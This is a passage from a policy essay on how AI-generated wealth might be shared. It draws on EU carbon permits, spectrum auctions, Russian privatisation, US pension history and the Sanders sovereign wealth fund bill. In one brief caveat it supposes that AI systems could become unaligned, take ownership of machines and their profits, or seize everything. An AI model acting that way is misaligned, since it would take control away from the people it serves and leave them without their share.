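Britain could have won its power industry's consent with far fewer free permits. Power companies received 134 million a year, but according to the same report the industry would have broken even with 45 million, about a third as many. Some companies could still fare worse than the industry as a whole. In a model of four other countries, several companies that relied heavily on coal or gas would have lost money if they had had to buy all their permits. Governments could have compensated only those companies, but they gave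 free permits to nearly everyone.

### How long the correction took

From 2013, power companies in most EU countries had to buy their permits at auction. This correction took eight years. It was easier because governments had issued permits for one trading period at a time, so they could stop giving them away without confiscating anything. The power companies also had a weak case for further help, because they had shown that they could pass on the cost and could hardly move generation far from the households they supplied.

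Governments also stood to gain. The EU Emissions Trading System has raised more than €270 billion since 2013, about three-quarters of which went to member states, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026).

Heavy industry has kept its free permits much longer. Steel and fertiliser makers compete with foreign firms that pay no carbon price, and governments fear they would move abroad. Free permits issued since 2013 were worth about €255 billion, nearly as much as the scheme raised. The EU was finally able to plan an end to them because it created another form of protection, a levy on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, which it began to phase in this year. Free permits for the industries that the levy protects were supposed to shrink as it grew, and to disappear by 2034.

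That date is now in doubt. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Q&A* that in March ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the trading system an "existential risk" to important industries. In July the Commission proposed extending the free permits to 2038, provided companies invest the full value of their permits in cutting emissions within the EU. Negotiations continue, and Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) describes a leaked compromise whose concessions on free permits worry environmental groups.

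Companies still get about 43% of all permits free. If the new date holds, industry will have received free permits for 33 years, even though governments could revise the scheme's rules at regular intervals. A constitutional clause that favoured existing owners would presumably last longer.

### Buying back the American airwaves

For decades, the United States gave broadcasters their licences for free. Coase argued in 1959 that the government should sell the right to use radio frequencies. According to Forethought, people treated the idea of auctioning these rights as a joke when economists first seriously proposed it. The first American auction, in 1994, raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions.

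The auctions left broadcasters with the frequencies they already had. When mobile phone companies wanted some of the television frequencies, the government held an auction in 2017 and used money from the companies' bids to pay stations to give up their channels. Later, the winning bidders for another band had to pay satellite companies to leave it early. In both cases, part of what bidders paid for a public resource went to firms that held it under the old rules.

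Cancelling the licences would have been hard to defend, because many stations had changed hands. Suppose a free licence earns $10 million a year above the normal return on a station's equipment. At an interest rate of 5%, somebody will pay about $200 million for it. The first holder takes the $200 million and leaves, while the buyer earns only an ordinary return. If the government later cancels the licence, the buyer loses $200 million without having received a windfall. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the "transitional gains trap" in 1975.

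The same thing could happen to AI shares. A pension fund that buys them today pays for the profits investors expect. If, in ten years' time, a legislature claims a fifth of those profits, much of the loss will fall on whoever owns the shares then, while founders and early investors who have sold will escape it. Delay can therefore make a correction harder even if ordinary people keep all their leverage, because more of the owners will have paid in full for what the state wants to take.

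### Present shares, present wealth and present citizenship

Allocation rules for AI wealth could preserve today's distribution. For example, if governments reserved scarce electricity for AI companies in proportion to the computing capacity they already ran, the benefit would go to the companies' shareholders, and people who own no shares would get almost nothing.

Such a rule would also encourage waste if companies anticipated it. Sijm and colleagues note that power companies had reason to keep their output high if they expected it to determine how many permits they would get later. An AI company might similarly build data centres it did not need.

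A rule based on citizenship excludes foreigners, although it looks fairer. If the United States gave its citizens the tradeable claims on star systems that Forethought discusses, about 96% of the world's people would get none. A bookkeeper in Lagos who lost her job to AI software would get nothing, even if her writing had helped train it. National rules are still the easiest to enact because foreigners can't vote.

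In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann prefer a worldwide division. They revive Inheritance Day, a 1986 proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler under which everyone alive on a given day would receive an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in space. Even this rule favours people already alive, because the division would happen only once and parents would have to provide for later children out of their own shares. A couple with two children would get four shares. If they had a third child a year later, five people would have to live on four shares, while a childless couple would still have one each.

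Peterson and colleagues expect less opposition to Inheritance Day than to ordinary redistribution, because nobody would have to give up property. Europe's experience with carbon permits suggests this may be too optimistic. No company owned the right to emit carbon dioxide before 2005, but companies that had always emitted it for free were able to insist on free permits. Unclaimed resources are easiest to divide while few firms depend on them, which is a reason to agree early on how to divide space. However, an early agreement would do little for households that need an income long before anyone earns much in space.

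### Auctions compared with equal shares

An auction has advantages over letting firms take what they can. If ownership goes to whoever arrives first, firms will spend heavily on arriving first, and Peterson and colleagues count that spending as a loss to society. An auction avoids the race and raises public money. The government also does not have to work out which company would use the resource best, because that company should be willing to pay the most.

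Equal distribution gives everyone a claim directly, but an equal share is hard to define. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses, but nobody has a practical method for dividing planets, orbits and sunlight among billions of people who value them differently. A government could avoid this problem by auctioning the resources and sharing the money equally. If bidders paid the full value, everyone would receive as much as under an equal distribution.

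When a government auctions something worth much more than the existing economy, bidders may be unable to pay its full value. Suppose one person has wealth of 91, nine others have 1 each, and the government auctions new resources worth 10,000. If everyone bids all they have, the richest person gets 91% of the resources, and the government collects only 100 to share out.

| Method | The rich person ends with | Each of the others ends with |
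|---|---|---|
| Cash auction, with the proceeds shared equally | 9,110 | 110 |
| Equal distribution of the resources | 1,091 | 1,001 |

The auction makes everybody much richer but preserves most of the original inequality. Forethought similarly assumes that in a fair auction, twice as many dollars buy twice as many stars.

Borrowing would help people with less money to bid, since they could expect to repay the loans from what the resources earned, but lenders might still prefer the rich. A government could also sell short leases or take payment from later profits. It would then collect more as the resources proved valuable, provided it could still make the companies pay.

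Timing affects the choice between the two methods. While a resource is small compared with the wealth of likely bidders, a competitive auction can raise close to its expected value. A legislature auctioning something enormous should therefore be wary of selling it permanently in a single sale.

### Russia's privatisation vouchers

An equal distribution may not stay equal. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher representing a share of national wealth. Prices were rising extremely fast, and most people had never owned shares. According to Forethought, most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

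Shares that can be sold can end up with people who already have savings, even if no one acts foolishly. Suppose ten people each receive a share that will be worth 1,000 in ten years. Nine have rent to pay this week and sell for 50 each. The tenth has savings, buys all nine shares for 450, and ends up with shares that will be worth 10,000. The sellers may have had no better choice, because a larger sum in ten years would not have paid the rent.

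Vouchers were only one of the ways Russia privatised state enterprises. Managers and workers could also buy shares in their own enterprises on favourable terms. In 1995 the government began transferring large stakes in oil and metals companies to a few banks, through auctions with very little competition. Russia's experience is therefore a warning about auctions as well as equal shares.

Peterson and colleagues would hold most of each person's inheritance in trust and release it gradually. They also point to Poland, where 27 million people received vouchers in competing national funds that held shares in many companies. A fund protects people from choosing a bad company but does not help someone who has to sell immediately.

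The couple would be much better off receiving their shares before they lost their jobs than after. While they had two wages, they could afford to keep the shares and learn what they were worth. After a year without work, they would be in much the same position as the Russians who sold. This is a reason to distribute assets early, or at least to provide an income alongside them.

### What consent is worth

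Grandfathering can still be the right choice if the alternative is no agreement. Europe might have had no carbon market without free permits. Emissions in the sectors the market covers have fallen by more than half since 2005, according to the European Commission, though other policies and cheaper renewable energy also helped. Customers paid unfairly high electricity bills in the early years, but governments could improve the system once it existed.

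The argument for conceding part of a claim to get a quick agreement is stronger when households are losing leverage. If their leverage declines at a rate of 0.10 a year, a five-year fight for a fairer rule leaves them with 39% less than they could have obtained at the start. They would lose less by letting AI companies' owners keep 30% of their claim, provided this brought an immediate agreement and the terms were otherwise equally good. If the owners would have agreed for 10%, however, households would be giving up more than they needed to.

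Owners have an incentive to exaggerate what they need, so a legislature should ask for evidence of their losses before compensating them. The British power industry could have broken even with a third of the free permits it received. A fixed-term concession is also much safer than a permanent one, because the state can let it expire without taking anyone's property.

Some schemes can work without free allocations. In 2028 the EU is due to extend carbon trading to road transport and heating without giving any permits away. Dwyer reports that ten countries, including Italy and Poland, unsuccessfully asked the Commission in July to reconsider this second market as part of its review. The fuel suppliers who must buy the permits can pass the cost on to drivers and households, the people most likely to object. Some of the revenue will therefore go into a social fund for vulnerable households, and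 governments have agreed to release extra permits if the price rises above €45 a tonne.

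## What happened to company pensions when unions weakened

A company or government that agrees to an entitlement has to keep paying it for decades, perhaps to people who can no longer do anything for it in return. American company pensions provide a long record of how such promises fare. Unions won these pensions when a strike could shut down an industry, but the payments came due over many decades, as union membership fell from about a third of private-sector workers to about 6%.

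### What a defined-benefit pension promises

A defined-benefit pension pays a retired worker a set amount every month for life, usually based on years of service and often on salary. *Boeing workers’ anger over lost pensions behind vote to continue 6-week machinists* (Koenig and Bussewitz, 2024) describes a plan that pays Boeing's machinists $95 a month for each year of service, or $2,850 a month for thirty years of service. If the fund's investments do badly or retirees live longer than expected, the employer has to put in more money. With a 401(k), the savings account that has replaced pensions at most American companies, the worker bears those risks.

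An employer is supposed to build up the pension fund while its staff are still working, but how much it needs to set aside depends on a guess about investment returns. Suppose a 45-year-old worker has earned a pension of $10,000 a year, payable for 20 years from age 65. If the fund earns 5% a year, it needs about $47,000 in it today. If the employer assumes 7%, about $27,000 looks like enough. If it sets aside the smaller sum and the fund then earns 5%, the fund will hold only 58% of what it needs when she retires. Nobody has broken a promise, and the shortfall may not be obvious for twenty years, but in the meantime she is in effect lending the company the missing 42%.

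### How the car workers won it

The United Auto Workers (UAW) understood this danger early. According to UAW Region 9, a regional branch of the union, Chrysler readily agreed to the $100 monthly benefit the union had already won at Ford, but refused to set money aside for it. Chrysler's workers struck for 104 days in 1950 to get a funded plan.

In May of that year, General Motors signed a five-year contract that *Fortune* magazine called the "Treaty of Detroit". It gave workers a pension, separate from the federal Social Security pension, of $1.50 a month for each year of service, so someone with 25 years would get $37.50 a month. MotorCities, a heritage organisation, says the contract cost General Motors $1 billion, which the company thought worth paying to make its labour costs predictable.

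The union also gave up seeking a say in production and investment. According to *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts*, the agreements of 1948 and 1950 limited its demands to wages and benefits. In Grossman and Hart's terms, General Motors kept the residual rights of control. Its workers were promised income but had no say over where the company built its factories or when it closed them. Other employers later used such decisions to escape their pension promises.

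### Studebaker and the law of 1974

Studebaker, a smaller carmaker, closed its main plant in South Bend, Indiana, in 1963 and ended its pension plan. The Department of Labor's *Studebaker plant closes* reports that 3,600 workers who had reached 60 received their full pensions. The other 7,000 got at most 15% of what theirs were worth, and nearly 3,000 of them got nothing. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal agency that now insures company pensions, adds that workers under 40 got nothing and that many of those who received 15% had worked there for decades.

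Studebaker's fund was too small. New plans usually gave credit for years people had worked before the plan existed, so they began with a debt that the employer expected to pay off slowly. Many contracts also said that the company owed nothing beyond what was in the fund. One such clause led to a case reproduced on the legal website Justia. After closing a plant, a manufacturer called Nachman ended its pension plan the day before much of a new federal pension law took effect. The fund could pay only about 35% of the benefits workers had a right to. The company argued that it owed no more, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against it.

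That law was the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which President Ford signed on Labor Day 1974. Business Insurance (2014) traces the campaign for it to Studebaker's collapse. The law made employers fund their plans for the first time and hold the money in a trust, where neither the company nor its creditors could take it. It gave workers vested rights, so after a certain number of years they kept their pension even if they quit or were fired. It also barred employers from reducing benefits that workers had already earned, and it created the PBGC, funded by employer premiums, to pay pensions when a plan failed.

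### The line between earned and future benefits

ERISA protects the benefits a worker has already earned, called accrued benefits, but does not require her employer to let her earn more. Unless a union contract prevents it, the employer can close the plan to new staff or freeze it so that existing staff stop earning benefits.

A freeze can cost a worker far more than it appears to. Suppose a plan pays a yearly pension of 1.5% of final salary for each year of service. A 45-year-old woman who has worked at the company for 20 years and earns $50,000 has so far earned a pension of $15,000 a year. Her salary will rise by 3% a year until she retires at 65.

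| What the employer does when she is 45 | Her yearly pension at 65 |
|---|---|
| Keeps the plan going | $54,000 |
| Stops counting further years, but still uses her final salary | $27,000 |
| Freezes the plan completely | $15,000 |

With a complete freeze, she loses nearly three-quarters of the pension she expected, although her employer has not reduced any benefit that the law protects. Inflation will reduce the value of what remains, because ERISA does not require pensions to rise with prices.

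Koenig and Bussewitz report that about four in ten private-sector workers had a traditional pension in the 1980s, compared with one in ten today. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Retirement Benefits in the Private Sector* (2026) counts everyone whose employer offers one, so its figures are higher, but they also fell, from 20% in 2010 to 14% in 2025. Over the same period, access to 401(k)s and similar accounts, which don't guarantee an income as pensions do, rose from 59% to 70%.

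Weaker unions were probably only part of the reason company pensions declined. The stock market did well in the 1980s and 1990s, and many people were happy to manage their own savings. After share prices fell in the early 2000s, employers had to make up the losses in their pension funds, and many decided to freeze or close their plans. ERISA may also have contributed, because an employer that cannot take back an earned benefit has more reason to avoid granting new ones, and no law required companies to offer pensions. A similar law for AI dividends could secure existing claims while discouraging companies from granting new ones.

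### Steel, airlines and the limits of insurance

Between 2002 and 2005, several large steel companies and airlines went bankrupt and left their pension plans to the PBGC. Its *Top 10 Firms Presenting Claims (1975-2005)* puts the claim from United Airlines at $7.1 billion, for about 122,500 people, and the one from Bethlehem Steel at $3.7 billion, for 97,000. Together with US Airways and LTV Steel, these two firms accounted for about half the value of all the claims the PBGC had received in thirty years. ASPPA, an association of pension professionals, also lists a $4.8 billion claim from the car-parts maker Delphi in 2009.

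ERISA's funding rules had not prevented this. Some of the companies had paid little or nothing into their plans for years before they failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Health of the Pension Guaranty Benefit Corporation (PBGC)*. By September 2004 the insurance programme for single-company plans had a deficit of $23.3 billion. Congress tightened the funding rules in 2006.

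The insurance also has a cap, which hit airline pilots especially hard. PLANSPONSOR's *PBGC Assumes US Airways Pension Plan* reports that the US Airways pilots' plan had $1.2 billion in assets and owed $3.7 billion. The PBGC expected to add about $600 million, which left roughly half of what the plan had promised uncovered. Pilots had large pensions, and at the time they had to retire from airline flying at 60, an age at which the cap is lower.

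Most workers in failed plans currently receive everything they had earned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026). Dhillon (2026), the PBGC's director, gives this year's limit on guaranteed pensions as $93,477 for someone who retires at 65 from a single company's plan. The PBGC's single-company programme has also recovered, and had a surplus of $62.2 billion at the end of the 2025 financial year, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*.

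The guarantee is much weaker for multiemployer plans, in which a union and many employers, such as trucking or building firms, share one fund. For each year of service, it covers the first $11 of monthly pension the worker has earned and three-quarters of the next $33. A worker with 30 years of service is therefore guaranteed at most $12,870 a year, and this limit does not rise with wages or prices.

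By 2020 many of these plans had almost run out of money, and so had the part of the PBGC that insured them. Congress rescued them in 2021 with Treasury money, through a bill that passed the Senate by only 50 votes to 49. The actuarial firm Milliman reports that by the end of the 2025 financial year the PBGC had approved $74.1 billion for 174 plans, in principle enough to pay their benefits until 2051. Truck drivers who would have received a fraction of their pensions are now getting them in full, which the insurance scheme could never have afforded.

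### Detroit, 2013–14

ERISA and the PBGC do not cover the pensions of city employees, but Michigan's constitution prohibits the state and its cities from impairing them. After Detroit went bankrupt in July 2013, the court held that federal bankruptcy law overrode this protection. Bond Case Briefs' *Detroit's New Bankruptcy Plan Proposes Lower Pension, Creditor Payouts* (2014) describes an early plan to cut the pensions of general retirees by 26% if they voted for it and 34% if they did not.

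The retirees ended up losing much less. *Oral Opinion on the Record* (Rhodes, 2014), the judge's explanation of why he approved the final plan, sets out the terms. General retirees took a 4.5% cut and lost all future increases for inflation. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their full pensions but lost 45% of their inflation increases. The city froze the old plans and moved its current staff to less generous ones. The state, several charitable foundations and supporters of the city's art museum contributed $816 million over 20 years, partly to keep the city from having to sell its art.

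Losing their inflation increases cost general retirees more than the 4.5% cut to their pensions. The city had estimated that this loss was equivalent to a 13% cut, which brings their total loss to about 17%. Only the 4.5% cut was visible when the reductions began. Michigan Public's *Detroit pension cuts kick in as part of bankruptcy plan* (2015) reports that the reductions affected roughly 12,000 retirees, and that about 1,450 with very low incomes qualified for help.

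The retirees still had some leverage because nobody knew how the courts would rule on their constitutional rights. Rhodes put their chance of winning an appeal against the bankruptcy at about 25%. They might also have sued the state for failing to protect their pensions, and it could have owed them $3 billion. The state settled that claim for $195 million, an amount Rhodes thought was perhaps at the lowest end of the reasonable range. This is the kind of agreement Forethought describes, because the state had a reason to pay only while it might still lose.

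The constitution also helped pensioners indirectly, even though the court would not enforce its protection of pensions. By the city's published estimate, pensioners recovered about 60% of what it owed them, while the main group of other unsecured creditors recovered 13%. That group voted against the plan by 97 to 93, so Rhodes had to decide whether the difference was unfair. He held that it was not, partly because the people of Michigan had singled out pensions for protection and anyone lending to a Michigan city could have known this.

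### The Boeing strike of 2024

In 2013, while deciding where to build its new 777X airliner, Boeing told its machinists around Seattle that they would have to give up their pension plan to get the work. They rejected the first offer by a wide margin. Labor Notes' *Boeing Machinists End 53-Day Strike with 38 Percent Raise* (2024) recounts that the union's national leaders put a similar offer to a vote a few weeks later, when many longtime workers were out of town. The union's own announcement, the IAM's *Machinists at Boeing Vote to Accept Historic 777X Proposal* (2014), reports that members accepted it by 51% to 49%.

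Every existing machinist got a signing bonus and kept the pension they had earned, but could not add to it after 2016. Boeing would pay into savings accounts instead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing machinists narrowly approve 777X contract* gives the rate for existing staff as 10% of pay for two years, then 6%, then 4%. People hired later, who had no vote on the contract, would get no pension.

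Ten years later the machinists were in a far stronger position, because Boeing had put the 777X assembly line near Seattle and could not easily move it. On 13 September 2024, 33,000 of them went on strike and stopped production of the 737, 767 and 777. *Boeing factory strike ends as union workers vote to accept contract* (Koenig, Wasson and Schoenbaum, 2024) cites an estimate that the strike was costing Boeing about $50 million a day. After 53 days, the machinists had pushed the company's offered pay rise from 25% to 38% over four years. They had also asked for their pension plan back, but Boeing said there was "no scenario" in which it would restart a defined-benefit plan for anyone.

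Cost may explain Boeing's refusal. Bank of America's analysts estimated that restoring the pension could cost more than $1.6 billion a year. Labor Notes puts the total cost of the strike at $5.5 billion, or about three and a half years of the restored pension at that rate. Even a very expensive strike could therefore be cheaper for Boeing than a pension commitment lasting decades. The machinists may also have been less united on pensions than on pay, because only 42% of them had worked there long enough to have any benefits under the old plan.

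During the strike, Boeing did offer to raise the benefits these workers had already earned, from $95 to $105 a month for each year of service. For someone with 16 years in the plan, that is an extra $160 a month. Boeing could estimate the cost of this offer fairly closely, but restarting the plan would have exposed the company again to the risks it had escaped.

Few if any unions have won back a traditional pension after losing it. IBM reopened its plan in 2024, but the plan had a surplus that IBM could use instead of contributing to workers' 401(k)s. The Boeing case suggests that leverage helps more in defending an entitlement than in restoring one. But this was only one strike, at a company that was deep in debt and losing billions.

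### Pensions that voters stand behind

Government workers have kept their pensions much more often than private-sector workers. The Pension Rights Center calculates that 91% of state and local government workers who take part in a retirement plan have a traditional or similar pension. ERISA and the PBGC do not cover these workers, so legal protection cannot explain the difference, though some states, like Michigan, protect pensions in their constitutions.

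Votes are a likely explanation. Public employees and retirees help choose the people who set their pensions, whereas a Boeing retiree has no say in who runs Boeing. But governments also rarely go out of business and cannot move a school or fire station to a cheaper state, and about a third of their workers still belong to unions. It is hard to say how much each of these differences contributes.

Social Security is a clearer case of a promise that depends on votes. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that workers have no contractual right to it, so Congress can reduce it by ordinary law. When the system ran short of money in 1983, Congress asked relatively little of people who had already retired. They waited six months longer for an inflation increase, and the better-off began paying some tax on their benefits. Younger workers bore much more of the cost. People born in 1960 or later must wait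 until 67 instead of 65 for a full pension. Congress drew much the same line as ERISA does, though no law required it to.

### Which lessons carry over to AI wealth

Most of an entitlement to AI wealth may be unprotected, like pension benefits that workers haven't yet earned. If a legislature promises every adult $20,000 a year, nobody has earned next year's payment yet, so cancelling it resembles a pension freeze more than a cut to accrued benefits. Shares that people already hold in their own accounts are more like accrued benefits. Universal basic capital therefore has an advantage over a universal basic income, provided people don't have to sell the capital to pay rent.

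A legislature could give an income some of the same protection by letting people earn it gradually. Suppose adults earn one-fortieth of the full payment, or $500 a year for life, for each year they live in the country. If a later government froze the scheme after ten years, people who had been adults throughout would keep $5,000 a year. This would be too slow for the couple in the rented flat if they lost their jobs in the second year, when they would have earned only $1,000 a year each. The legislature could credit them with past years, as company plans did, but it would then start with a large debt and need a fund to match it. If their daughter was seven when the scheme began, she would be 17 at the freeze and would have earned nothing.

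Chrysler's workers were right to strike over funding, because a separate fund can outlast the company that paid into it, unlike a promise to pay out of future profits. Pension insurance is harder to copy for AI dividends. The PBGC can cover a failed steelmaker because thousands of other employers pay premiums, and it still fell deep into deficit when two industries failed together. If a handful of AI companies owed most of the country's dividends, the failure of one or two could overwhelm any insurer except the state.

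The comparison is weakest on what people gave in return. A pension is deferred pay for work already done, so a company that cancels it keeps labour it has not fully paid for, which is a simple form of hold-up. Judges and voters readily see this as unfair. The bookkeeper might argue that her old accounts helped train the software that replaced her, but no contract set their value, so owners could more easily present her dividend as charity. A government could strengthen the claim by giving companies land or a grid connection in exchange for shares, because a court can enforce an exchange.

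Another reason Rhodes gave for favouring Detroit's pensioners was that the city depended on its employees and needed to keep them motivated. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken reasons like this.

People with claims on AI wealth would at least be a large group, unlike the machinists or Detroit's retirees. A payment to every adult would be in much the same political position as Social Security, as long as elections still decided who governed.

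## A guaranteed minimum or a share of the total

A legislature could design an entitlement to AI wealth as a floor or a proportional share. A floor would pay everyone a guaranteed minimum however much the country produced, much as a traditional pension pays a set amount. A proportional share would pay a fixed percentage of output, profits or capital income, so it would rise and fall with the economy, as a 401(k) does with its investments. Under a hybrid, people would get whichever was larger.

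Let Y be annual output per person, F the floor and *s* the percentage share. A guaranteed minimum pays each person F a year, a share pays *s*·Y, and a combination pays whichever is larger. Suppose prices stay constant and output starts at $100,000 per person. With a floor of $15,000 and a share of 15%, all three pay $15,000 at first.

| Output per person | Floor | Share | Hybrid | Cost of the floor, as a share of output |
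|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves to $50,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 | $15,000 | 30% |
| Stays at $100,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | 15% |
| Doubles to $200,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 7.5% |
| Rises tenfold to $1,000,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 1.5% |

With a floor, the people who fund it bear the risk of a slump but keep all the gains from growth. With a share, the recipients' income rises and falls with the economy. The couple in the rented flat would find it very hard to go from $15,000 each to $7,500, whereas the owner of a data centre could probably cope with a similar percentage loss. A hybrid of the two protects the couple from the slump and gives them part of the growth.

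The hybrid equals the share plus a top-up of max(F − *s*·Y, 0), which is payable only if output falls below $100,000. If the four outcomes in the table were equally likely, the hybrid would pay $52,500 on average, only slightly more than the share's $50,625. But the top-up would fall due when the economy had shrunk and money was short, so the government would need reserves or good credit to pay it.

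A legislature could also combine the same floor with a smaller share. At 5%, people would get $15,000 until output tripled, and $50,000 if it rose tenfold. Owners who thought output could not triple would expect to pay nothing beyond the floor. The Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to share part of any extraordinarily large profits, relies on similar reasoning.

### What owners might accept early

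A floor that starts at 15% of output would eventually take only 1.5% if output rose tenfold, so owners who expect that growth should find it cheap. Owners who expect AI to disappoint may prefer the share, because the floor could take 30% of output in a slump. The companies that predict explosive growth therefore have the weakest grounds for calling a floor unaffordable.

If the growth arrives, a floor is also easier to enforce. After a tenfold rise, owners would save $150,000 per person by breaking a promise to pay a share, but only $15,000 by breaking a promise to pay a floor. A weakened electorate or court might be able to protect the smaller sum but not the larger one. In a slump, owners would gain more by breaking the promise of a floor than the promise of a share.

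A guaranteed minimum leaves more to decide later, since a legislature can start low and raise it once the size of the AI economy is clear. But people would have to win each increase, perhaps after losing most of their bargaining power. A share of the total keeps up with growth without another negotiation, but it is harder to raise or lower because households and investors will have planned around the percentage.

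Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income fixed in money would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. If output per person grew by 10% a year, a $15,000 floor would fall from 15% of output per person to less than 6% in ten years. The legislature could tie the floor to average income instead, but the floor would then behave much like a share. Fixed amounts also caused the trouble on the Colorado River, where the total turned out smaller than expected. A floor carries the same risk, though anyone who expects AI to make the country much richer would probably consider it remote.

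### Is a floor enough?

The case for stopping at a floor is that people mainly need food, medicine, a home and some security, and someone else having a trillion dollars doesn't take these away. In the example, a family of four would have $60,000 a year, which would buy more if AI made most goods cheaper. If people value income by its logarithm, raising someone's income from $1,000 to $15,000 does them as much good as raising it from $15,000 to $225,000. A modest floor would therefore provide much of the benefit of a far larger payment.

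Housing is a partial exception. Robots may build houses cheaply, but they cannot make more land near a particular school. Suppose every household in a city spends a tenth of its income on land, and the supply of land is fixed. If total income rises tenfold, so does the price of land, and a family whose guaranteed minimum hasn't changed can afford only a tenth as much land. A family receiving a fixed share of total income could afford as much as before.

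This may take a long time to become serious. Trammell and Patel, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, put natural resources at less than 5% of income, a share they find has been fairly flat historically. People without jobs could also move somewhere cheaper because they wouldn't have to commute, although the couple might have to leave their relatives and their children's friends.

Status poses a similar problem, because growth cannot give more people a place at the most admired school. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things "positional goods" in 1976. Somebody with $15,000 in a country where the average is $1 million would rarely get one. How much this matters is partly a question of values, and people might care less about rank if nobody's livelihood depended on it.

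Political influence is a stronger reason to care about relative position. A campaign donation or a team of lobbyists has less effect if the other side can spend a hundred times as much. Trammell and Ho worry that in a world of self-replicating drones, the wealthiest could easily turn their resources into undue political or economic power. People who depend on a guaranteed minimum might then be unable to stop its abolition. So even a person who cares only about having enough has some reason to care how much the wealthiest have.

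### Why claims on capital keep their value

In the model of Growiec and colleagues, people or AI software provide the thinking and physical capital, including chips and robots, does the work, and neither is much use without the other. Suppose the van driver's firm has ten vans and needs ten drivers. While only people can drive, drivers are scarce and earn a wage. Once software can drive and an extra copy costs almost nothing, the firm has as many drivers as it wants but still only ten vans. Only another van would let it deliver more parcels, so nearly all the income goes to whoever owns the vans.

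The model can express this with a production function in which machines and thinking are hard to substitute for each other. Let K be the amount of physical capital and S the amount of thinking, from people and AI together. With one convenient choice of its parameters,

output = 2KS/(K + S) and capital's share of income = S/(S + K)

If K is 1, capital's share rises from 50% when S is 1 to 90% when S is 9 and 99% when S is 99. Over that whole range, output rises only from 1 to 1.98, because there are too few machines to use the extra thinking. Firms will build more machines, but software fills each new one almost at once, so capital's share approaches 100%.

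Policies that leave the distribution of capital income alone then lose their effect. Two kinds keep working: universal basic capital, and a basic income that the state funds by taxing capital and ties to capital income. Suppose all income comes from capital, and the state distributes a fraction *q* of it equally. The Gini coefficient then falls from G to

(1 − *q*)G

Trammell and Patel give an illustrative Gini coefficient of 0.95 for a fully automated economy. To lower this to the present American figure of 0.42, the state would have to distribute about 56% of capital income. Distributing 5% would lower it only to 0.90. A floor that initially took 15% of output would lower it to 0.81, but after tenfold growth the same floor would leave it at 0.94.

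One advantage of promising a share of capital income rather than of output is that the payment would grow as wages disappeared, without anyone having to decide when automation had gone far enough. If capital earns 40% of income today, 15% of capital income is 6% of output. Once capital earned all income, the same share would be 15% of output.

In the model, universal basic capital and a well-indexed basic income produce much the same after-tax income distribution. But universal basic capital also changes who owns the machines, and it grows automatically with the capital stock. Growiec and colleagues think people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. They also mention a proposal by Garman to base each company's contribution on its domestic sales, so that it could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

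All of this assumes that AI remains aligned, pursuing aims its human owners would accept and leaving them in charge. If AI systems came to own machines and reinvest the profits themselves, people might be left sharing the income from a shrinking part of the economy. If AI seized everything, Growiec and colleagues write, "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant". The model is also deliberately simple. It gives directions of change rather than forecasts, and it leaves out the possibility that owners could use politics to repeal the tax.

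### Control over the machines

To address the political side, Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy ranks below all of them, since owners give money away but recipients get no control over the capital.

| Proposal | What citizens control | An obvious weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Votes for lawmakers, who can tax and regulate companies | Lawmakers can repeal it, and companies can move |
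| Sovereign wealth fund | The state's votes as a shareholder | The government can spend the income on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Their own votes and dividends as shareholders | Companies can keep their profits, and people may sell |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines they can redirect, shut down or destroy | A mistake or an attack could stop essential services |

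The argument for more control is historical. Industrialisation brought workers together in cities and made it worthwhile to teach them to read, and both changes helped them organise and strike for political rights. A basic income might not last once people can no longer strike. A kill switch would restore something like that power, because people could shut down the machines instead of withholding their labour.

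The earlier bargaining example shows what this could be worth. People and owners together produced 100, the owners could produce 90 alone, and people received 5. If people could switch off a fifth of the owners' machines, the owners could produce only 72 alone, and an equal split of the gain from cooperating would give people 14. If people could also run those machines themselves and produce 18, they would get 23. People therefore gain more from being able to run the machines than from only being able to switch them off.

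Trammell and Ho describe kill switches mainly to illustrate the principle, and accept that installing them badly in critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. They also note that control cannot really be measured on one scale. A state fund that votes a large block of shares may influence a company more than millions of small shareholders who rarely vote, and some schemes might hand out shares without voting rights.

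The state could instead pay everybody cash and let those who want control buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons not to rely on this. People used to earning wages may save too little, widely spread ownership protects neighbours as well as the owner, and a large fund can invest more cheaply or in private companies closed to small savers. The couple would have a simpler reason not to buy shares, because they would need to pay their rent first.

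Ownership still depends on a government that respects it, since a legislature that can repeal a basic income might also be able to confiscate shares. But shares people already hold, like accrued pension benefits, are usually harder to take away than next year's basic income payment.

### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Sanders has proposed the largest transfer of ownership. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the computing equipment for them or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares to the government to give it half of the company's equity. *An End to AI Competition?*, by the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue another 100 to the Treasury. An investor who held ten shares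 would then own 5% of the company instead of 10%. If the company later issued more shares, it would have to transfer more to the government to keep the public stake at half.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that a 5% annual payout could give everyone more than $1,000. That payout would total $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. A family of four would get about $4,100. The total would equal about 2% of American wages and benefits. To pay everyone $15,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would have to be worth about $102 trillion, nearly fifteen times the estimate.

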